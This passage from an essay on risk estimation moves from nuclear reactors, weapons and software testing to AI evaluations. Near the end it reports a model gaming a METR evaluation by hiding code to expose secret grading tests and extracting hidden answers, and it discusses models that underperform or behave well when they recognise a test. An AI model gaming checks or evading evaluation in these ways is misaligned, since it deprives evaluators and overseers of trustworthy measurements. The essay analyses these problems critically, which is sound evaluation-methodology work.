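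NRC staff later used operating experience to estimate how often shutdown systems fail. They counted one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign operation, found during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany. But a broken shutdown system causes harm only if the reactor needs it before someone finds the fault. With monthly tests, the system would stay broken for two weeks on average, so the chance that it would not work when needed came to about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. A single failure is thin evidence, but the error was apparently much smaller than the control-rod arithmetic suggested.

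Lewis and colleagues also found that Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off that made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked it. The reviewers also doubted the claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. In other ways the study overstated the risk. It did not allow for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and it often used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation. Nobody could say how far these errors cancelled out.

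Others in the industry reached somewhat different conclusions. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error range was too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, says that EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, thought the range was perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated". Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, only its uncertainty, and that he believed Rasmussen agreed.

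Most people who relied on the study had probably read only its executive summary, which did not emphasise the uncertainty enough. In January 1979, the NRC responded to the review by withdrawing any past endorsement of the summary and accepting that the study had not been adequately peer reviewed. Lewis's group had complained that the study's calculations were very difficult to follow, so outside experts could hardly check them. A reader who can't trace a number back to its data should give it little weight, however many analysts worked on it.

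### One shuttle, two estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), says the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that, at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

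The two figures were based on quite different evidence. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from rockets that went off course, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier launches, of which about 1 in 25 had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets, and that very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, and they had apparently treated a safety target as an estimate.

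NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the others in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. Even the engineers may have been optimistic about the early flights. In 2011, NASA analysts used what they had learned since to put the risk of the first few missions at around 1 in 10.

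Estimates can differ for reasons other than pressure from managers. The European Union's ASSURANCE project asked seven teams to analyse the same ammonia storage plant. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues found that the teams' estimates of the frequency and consequences of the same accidents differed greatly. If the plant's owner had hired only one of these teams, nobody would have seen the disagreement. Hiring a second team is expensive, but comparing the teams' results is one of the few ways reviewers can directly measure how much a result depends on the analysts.

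### What if the analysis is wrong?

A stated probability is reliable only if the analysis behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, discusses this problem using the safety of particle colliders as its main example. Physicists had argued that the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was extremely small, but their argument might contain a mistake in its theory, model or arithmetic.

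Let *X* be the accident and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The first part is the stated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose the analysts state a risk of 1 in 10⁹. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10⁴. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷. The total is therefore about 1 in 10⁷, a hundred times the stated risk. If the analysts refined their work and stated a risk of 1 in 10¹² instead, the total would barely change, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

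This problem is smaller for less extreme claims. If there was a 10% chance that the analysis behind Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 was seriously flawed, and the true risk in that case was 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be about 1 in 7,000. That is only about three times the stated figure, even though this example assumes a much higher chance of a flaw.

The two extra numbers are themselves guesses. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg looked at how often scientific journals retract papers, and argued that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw was, if anything, too low. The risk if the argument fails is usually harder to estimate. The record of similar systems sometimes gives a rough idea, as it did for rockets, but without such a record two sensible people may disagree by a factor of a thousand. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that the risk if the argument is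 flawed matters more than the exact probability the argument gives.

It also gives a good reason to want a second, separate argument for safety. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, this would bring the total risk back down to about 1.1 in 10⁹. Two arguments that rely on the same test or the same computer model give much less protection.

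Rasmussen's team had started from a similar idea, proposing to calculate the failure probability under each possible model and weight it by the chance that the model was right. Lewis and colleagues accepted this approach but objected that the team could not list all the models and so replaced them with two convenient extremes. Where the evidence is this poor, they recommended giving bounds instead of a single figure and carrying the uncertainty through to the final result.

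A decision can remain in effect after the confidence that supported it has weakened. In 1983 officials chose a design for the Trident II missile's W88 warhead that did not use the less sensitive explosive and placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. According to the House Armed Services Committee's expert panel, it was better understood by 1990 how uncertain the probability was of a handling accident that scattered radioactive material. The panel wanted the government to collect the data and do the safety analyses before developing further weapons.

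### Using the numbers to rank weaknesses

Risk assessment is still useful. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use it more, mainly to decide which problems deserved attention. Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with certain valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and the industry had already dealt with it in the reactors affected. Engineers could rank this problem first without knowing whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

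The team had also found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down were important sources of risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Six months later, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a valve that stuck open. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

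This accident is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the headline probability. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC staff had counted was only about 3%. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, but this one gave it little support.

An analysis can rank accidents correctly even if its total probability is badly wrong. If every estimate is ten times too low, for example, the order stays the same. In the ASSURANCE exercise, the teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, even though their frequency estimates were very different. But teams that ranked accidents without probabilities, mainly by their consequences, sometimes reached completely different conclusions. A ranking is also misleading if the errors are much larger for some accidents than for others, as the Lewis group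 suspected for fires and earthquakes, or if the analysts left an accident out.

Even Stevens, who disliked numerical proofs of safety, suggested in late 1969 that the AEC use probabilistic models of its operations with nuclear weapons to decide where to spend money on improvements. The suggestion got lost in the AEC's bureaucracy for several years.

The NRC's later practice is a reasonable compromise. In 1989, the NRC drafted a successor to the *Reactor Safety Study*, covering five nuclear plants, and arranged a peer review of the draft's methods and conclusions. The NRC describes its current method of regulation as combining calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

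### "Very low" risk in AI system cards

AI developers mostly describe the risk of a catastrophe in words. In 2026, the system cards that developers publish about new models, and the risk reports that accompany them, have used levels such as "very low" and "low". In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic judged that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. That spring it used "very low" again for Claude Mythos Preview, although it acknowledged that the risk was higher than for its earlier models.

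People understand phrases such as "very unlikely" in different ways. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union or its allies would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Some organisations have since published scales that assign probabilities to such phrases, but the scales differ. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. An AI developer presumably means much less than 5% when it calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low". But readers cannot tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to allow the model's release.

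The old weapon requirements gave a number without a unit, but a level such as "very low" often has neither. It could apply to a single model over its whole period of use, to a year, or to everything the developer does. If it means 1 in 1,000 per model, and the industry releases 30 such models a year, the total is about 3% a year, which few people would call very low. The arithmetic is the same as Walske's. For harm that a model could do in a single conversation, the multiplier is the number of conversations, which is far larger. A failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about once a day in a service that handles a billion a day.

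These ratings rest on evidence. Developers test what a model can do, look for signs of deception or sabotage, and describe how they monitor and restrict it. But they have no failure rates for AI catastrophes, so they have to use judgement to get from that evidence to "very low". Relying on judgement doesn't by itself invalidate a rating. Lewis and colleagues defended expert judgement with the example of horse racing, where the odds at the start of a race match the results very closely over time. But people who bet on horses see the outcomes of thousands of races. The reviewers advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, which is roughly the position of anyone estimating the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe.

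Safeguards on AI models may not be independent either. A developer might argue that a dangerous model could cause harm only if its training, a second model that monitors it and a human reviewer all failed. But if the monitoring model comes from the same family, it may have the same blind spots, and a human who reviews only the cases it flags will not see what it misses. Multiplying the three failure rates would then not give the probability that all three safeguards fail.

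In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on those models and on the companies that make synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

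These estimates are still opinions, but they have a unit and a definite outcome, so other people can dispute them. Most of the experts did not expect AI models to reach the virologists' level before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that one model already had. Nobody could have caught a similar mistake in a forecast that only called the risk "low".

A developer that doesn't trust a single number could publish bounds, as Lewis and colleagues recommended for reactors, together with the harm and the period they cover. Readers could then make their own allowance for error. Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 per model. A reader who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the analysis is wrong, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, should put the total risk at about 1 in 17,000.

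## Working out what a clean test record proves

Analysts often defend a low estimate of accident probability by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. A clean record is evidence, but it is usually much weaker evidence than people expect. Anyone can estimate its strength from the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and no trial affects the next. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, set this chance to 5%:

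(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 clean trials and about 0.3% after 1,000.

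The result has "95% confidence" because a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.6.

### Twenty-three weapons in fires

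When William Stevens took charge of nuclear safety at Sandia in 1968, he gained access to accident reports that many weapon designers had never seen. By then, 23 US nuclear weapons had been through fires without detonating.

For 23 clean trials, the rule of three gives a limit of 13%, slightly above the exact figure of about 12% because the shortcut is less accurate for so few trials. So the record alone could not rule out a detonation in one out of eight fires involving a weapon. Nobody believed the risk was that high, but that belief was based on the weapons' design, and the 23 fires added little support for it.

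Showing in this way that the risk is no more than one in a million would take about three million burning weapons and no detonations. If ten weapons a year were in fires, that would take 300,000 years. The record that Stevens saw also does little to separate a safe weapon from a dangerous one. A weapon that detonated in one fire out of 1,000 would be a thousand times more dangerous than the one-in-a-million limit allows, but it would still have a 97.7% chance of getting through 23 fires without detonating. A weapon that just met the limit would have a 99.998% chance.

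Even the 12% limit assumes that the trials were independent and resembled the accidents still to come. Bombers often carried several weapons, so the 23 weapons could easily have been in far fewer than 23 fires. If there were only eight fires, and all the weapons in a fire tended to survive or fail together, the limit would rise to about 31%. Any of the 23 that were the older kind, with the fissile material stored separately, could not have exploded and should not count. Sandia's later tests found that the plastics around weapon circuits became dangerous within certain ranges of temperature and heating time. A weapon that burned too briefly to reach that range provides almost no evidence about how one would behave after half an hour in it.

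Deliberate tests have the same problem, since engineers have to guess what a real accident will be like. Before an aircraft engine enters service, its makers fire dead birds into it while it runs. In January 2009, an Airbus leaving New York hit a flock of Canada geese and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The geese were heavier than the birds the certification tests required. Everyone on board survived because the pilots landed on the Hudson River.

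In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee's expert panel said it was physically impossible for tests to confirm that a weapon's risk was as low as one in a million or one in a billion for every contingency. It still recommended more experiments to find the largest dangers and remove them. In a dispute, the panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed that a weapon was safe, so that a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

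### Ten billion hours of software testing

Engineers can run software as often as they like without destroying it, which they can't do with a bomb. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out how much this helps. They focused mainly on software that controls aircraft, where a typical requirement is no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

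Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, but each one causes trouble only when a particular input arrives, so from outside the failures look random. At the required rate, a single copy would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the required rate, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure, by the rule of three.

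One alternative Butler and Finelli examined was to plot how a program improves as engineers find and fix each bug, then project the trend forward. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs at the first bug to less than 0.1% at the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

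Faster testing helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 months of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save much time by speeding up the tests.

Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, which limits the benefit of having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict.

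A clean test record can easily hide a tendency for two versions to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and both fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure risk of about 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Using the rule of three, the engineer could claim only that the risk was below about 1 in 2,900 per hour.

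Others who work on software reliability broadly agree. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

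The software may still be good. Engineers can also inspect the code or prove mathematically that it meets its specification, and a test that finds a bug is always useful. Butler and Finelli's argument applies to people who claim a tiny failure rate on the basis of testing. Anyone who does this must be relying on some further assumption, and a reviewer should ask what it is.

### How one-point safety came to depend on a calculation

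The one-point safety of nuclear weapons relied on such an assumption. The requirement allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the high explosive goes off at a single point. Designers can test this by setting off the explosive at one point and measuring the yield, but each test destroys a device, so they could never run more than a few. In 1990, for example, Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, estimated in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the navy could replace its newest missile warhead with a safer one after one or two more nuclear tests.

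If these were simple pass-or-fail trials, two passes would leave a limit of 78%. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the explosive in six bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, and six passes would still leave a limit of 39%.

Designers measure the yield in a test and compare it with the yield they had calculated. If the two agree, they have some reason to trust the calculation for starting points they never tested. This is a sensible way to use a few expensive tests, but the one-in-a-million claim then depends on the calculation being right in cases where nobody has checked it.

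For years those calculations were two-dimensional, so they had to assume some symmetry, usually that the weapon and the explosion were the same all the way round an axis. In an accident, the blow can land anywhere on the weapon, so the explosion may not be symmetrical. According to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, the three-dimensional calculations of the late 1980s showed that the two-dimensional models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading.

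At about the same time, in early 1988, officials learned of a fault in the W79, a nuclear artillery shell. Investigators had found that the warhead could burst open if hit hard in a sensitive spot, according to press reports in May 1990, including the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*. Kidder lists three shells, the W48, W79 and W82, that did not entirely meet nuclear safety requirements. By December 1990 the government had modified some of the shells deployed with US forces. The panel kept its account of individual weapons in a classified chapter, so the public record does not firmly tie each shell to the three-dimensional results, but the dates and the type of fault make the connection likely.

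None of the weapons had failed a test or exploded in an accident in the meantime, so the record was still clean after the discovery. The tests now meant something different only because the calculation had changed.

The panel called the government's speed in dealing with the shells exemplary, though it complained that other problems had waited far too long. According to Kidder, the permanent repair needed no further nuclear tests. For older weapons awaiting replacement, he recommended mechanical safing, a physical device that prevents a nuclear explosion however many points of the high explosive go off. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict where the explosion will start. To meet the official criterion, however, a weapon must be one-point safe without any such device.

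### Why airliners do better

The safety record of airliners is puzzling if nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year and, in recent years, have had roughly one fatal accident for every few million flights. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) contrasts this record with the seemingly insurmountable problems of calculating such reliability in advance.

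Airline flights serve as trials, in far greater numbers than any test programme could run. A year with 40 million flights and no fatal accident would, by the rule of three, put the fatal accident rate below about 1 in 13 million flights. Even so, airliners fly fewer than 100 million hours a year, so the world's whole fleet would need more than a century to reach the ten billion hours in Butler and Finelli's example.

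But that only tells us about the aircraft already flying. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer attributes the safety of new ones to what the industry does with its experience, rather than to the official tests and calculations. *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, Li's review of the book, describes a cycle in which engineers collect data on faults in service, study the failures and keep refining the design. This works only if designs change slowly. Millions of earlier flights count as evidence about a new airliner if it closely resembles the last one, but otherwise the engineers have to start again with a much shorter record.

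Concorde, which was unlike any other airliner in service, carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal crash. Then in July 2000 one crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so even its perfect record had been compatible with a fatal crash about every 33,000 flights. Concorde had flown too little to justify its reputation as one of the safest airliners in the world.

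One reasonable objection to this explanation is that manufacturers sometimes make large changes successfully. Boeing built most of the 787's fuselage and wings from composite materials instead of aluminium, and the aircraft had no fatal crash in its first ten years. Tests and analysis before service must deserve some of the credit. In Downer's favour, manufacturers had spent decades using composites in tails and other parts before they built a whole airliner that way.

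The 737 MAX is a harder case because it was developed gradually from a 1960s aircraft. Both crashes involved new software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A design that has changed very little overall can still contain a part with no useful record, so a reviewer has to examine the new parts, however much of the design is old.

A clean record can also lose its value when manufacturing or maintenance gets worse, even if the design stays the same. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considers it ominous that such a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error endangered a flight.

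Downer doubts that other industries can easily copy aviation's methods. Nuclear power has far fewer machines and far less operating time. AI developers can learn quickly about common failures, because a popular model may handle more conversations in a day than airlines make flights in a year. But they replace their models within months, often with ones that have new abilities. The old model's record is then weak evidence about the abilities that make people worry about the new one.

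### Why failing a task is weak evidence of inability

With an AI model, a clean result often means that the model failed to do something dangerous. Evaluations give only a lower bound on ability, and Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that no method based only on a model's behaviour can do better. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Further training or a few worked examples in the prompt might turn a failure into a success.

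Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Evaluators don't need to find everything the model could do, only more than attackers could find. They may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can match a determined government.

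This exception makes their general claim less bleak than it sounds. No test gives an upper bound without some assumption about how the system works. Because bridge engineers understand steel, they can infer from a few load tests that a bridge will hold. Evaluators have no comparable theory of AI models, but they can still make a limited claim about what people with a given level of skill, money and access are likely to achieve with a model. That claim is much weaker if the concern is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out, or do badly on purpose when it recognises a test.

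Barnett and Thiergart also point out that developers often assume in their safety policies that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, so that a clean evaluation today makes it safe to keep working on the next model for a while. But the warning signs and the dangerous ability could appear together, or between two evaluations, so nobody knows how long a clean result remains valid.

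Sometimes evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half of the time.

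Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
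|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest, which counts cheating as failure, is the closest to a lower bound on honest programming ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. But breaking into a grading system is also an ability, and a reader worried about hacking should not count it as zero. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

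METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known that a different scoring rule made the result more than twenty times as large.

### Counting harmless answers

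Many AI safety tests look more like the weapon fires. Evaluators send a model hundreds of harmful requests and report that it refused them all. Kaur (2026) applies the rule of three to such results in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. After a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, the model could still give harmful answers to up to about 1 prompt in 174. For the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, the limit is about 1 in 700.

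Whether that is good enough depends on how rare the harm is:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against people who dismiss safety tests altogether. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, a set of 520 would almost certainly reveal it. The same test is nearly useless for rare harms. Evaluators need even more data to show that a new model is safer than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

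Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a harm rate above about 1 in 750, a clean result carries more evidence than a single harmful answer. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread, because it compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. At 1%, the worse model should give about five harmful answers in 520 and the better one two or three, so seeing only one also favours the better model, just less strongly than seeing none. No number of refusals can settle whether a model can produce the harmful answer at all, but one reproducible example can.

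Kaur assumes that evaluators could feasibly use at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result could not even halve the odds that a model is the worse of the two if the worse model's harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day could still give about 14 harmful answers daily. A rich developer could probably use far more than 100,000 prompts, since computers can send them and grade the answers automatically. AI evaluators can therefore run many more tests than Stevens, who could not practically have set fire to three million bombs, but they will struggle to produce a million prompts that really differ from each other.

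Existing test sets have the same problem as several weapons in one fire. They often contain many prompts written from a few templates, so a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. If prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150, and the limit on the harm rate rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

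Evaluators also have to say what they counted. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response from its Claude 2 model that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of those four prompts, about half the responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but nobody can work it out from the published figures.

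Adding more prompts to a test would not help if they don't resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some difference is expected, because the tests are meant to imitate users who are trying to cause harm, and most users aren't. But no large public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody can check how good the imitation is. Without some reason to think that the test resembles real use, a perfect score puts no limit on the rate of harm after release.

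Kaur's most useful suggestion is to measure the detection rate with a positive control. Evaluators would run the same procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous ability and see how often they find it. Suppose a team of experts succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a fixed set of prompts would need thousands of clean answers to lower the odds as much. But if the team also succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and the success rate against acceptable models is especially hard to measure. An expert campaign also counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred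 prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

Few developers publish such a detection rate. They more often report how frequently attacks succeeded, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions when such figures count as measurements of safety at all. A positive control would be a clear improvement and would partly answer Barnett and Thiergart, since evaluators could at least show that their methods find a dangerous ability when it is there. But it would not have helped the evaluators who underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws. To discover that their tools were too weak, they would have needed a model that someone had already shown could do better, and nobody had shown that until better tools existed.

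## Testing people and models that know they are being tested

The calculations in the last section assumed that a system behaves in a test as it will behave in use. A bomb in a fire cannot change its behaviour because it is being tested, but a missile crew can, and so can a car with the right software or an AI model that detects the test. If the tested party recognises the test and gains by passing, a faulty one may pass almost as often as a sound one.

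Suppose a review catches 95% of serious faults, so that a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.55%. If half of the faulty systems recognise that they are being reviewed and behave well until the review ends, the detection rate falls to 47.5%. A pass then leaves a 5.5% chance of a fault, though the reviewers would write the same report in both cases.

### How the US military inspects its nuclear units

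Every US military unit that stores, maintains or moves nuclear weapons must undergo regular inspections. The Air Force calls its version a nuclear surety inspection, where "surety" means safety, security and reliability. The Department of Defense's *DoD NWTI System* (1996) sets a maximum of 18 months between inspections, and commanders use the results to certify units for nuclear work. Inspectors look at technical operations, tools, storage, security, safety, transport and the programme that screens staff for reliability. They watch crews perform many of these tasks, often on training weapons because the rules restrict work on real ones.

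A typical Air Force inspection took 65 to 80 inspectors six to eight days and ended in a rating of either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, according to *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary.

Units usually had plenty of time to prepare for inspections. An Air Force review after the Minot incident, described below, found that inspectors scheduled visits as much as 18 months ahead. Commanders could choose their best people and equipment, and they often negotiated the dates. The reviewers called this "cherry-picking" and thought it hid what the units could really do, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing. General Douglas Raaberg, who led a separate investigation of the incident, found no evidence of cherry-picking in the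 past inspections he examined, but he had not set out to assess the whole inspection system. The 1996 rules already allowed inspections with limited notice.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles south, six to a pylon. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without.

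Staff at Minot changed which pylon was due to go but didn't update the documents that crews used every day, so the crews collected a pylon that still had its warheads. Four groups should have checked what was in the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. None did so properly, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). An officer on the B-52 inspected only the harmless one of the two pylons (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*).

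On 30 August the bomber flew more than 1,400 miles with six nuclear warheads that the pilots didn't know about. It then sat at Barksdale for nine hours until a convoy crew followed the correct procedure and found them. By then the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

The four checks were far from independent, which made them much more likely to all miss the same mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that everyone assumed someone else would check. The routine at Minot encouraged this assumption. Crews had started connecting the trailer during the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began. They no longer signed for bomber weapons at each handover. The warning that a pylon held no warheads had been reduced from placards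 and orange cones to one sheet of paper.

Inspectors had regularly examined these activities and usually gave Minot favourable reports. Raaberg reviewed inspections back to 1996 and found various deficiencies, but none that gave warning of the incident. The Defense Science Board found no surety inspection in which anyone had questioned the informal change to the handover rules.

Crews may have followed the full procedure only when inspectors were present, or inspectors may have seen the shortcuts and not recognised them as faults. The Air Force had no formal training for its inspectors, and the instructions were so vague that some crews didn't think "verify" required a physical check. The board's members discovered that confusion by talking to crews after the flight. The two explanations would be hard to separate now, but the second probably mattered at least as much as the first, and more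 surprise visits would not have solved it.

The inspections that followed support this view. Between September 2007 and April 2008, when Air Force inspectors should have been most alert, they rated 20 of 21 units satisfactory. Inspectors from a Defense Department agency joined the same visits and considered five units unsatisfactory, but only the Air Force team's rating counted. If the department's inspectors were right, at least four of the 20 passes were wrong. The department's inspectors may have been stricter, but the board also found the results hard to believe.

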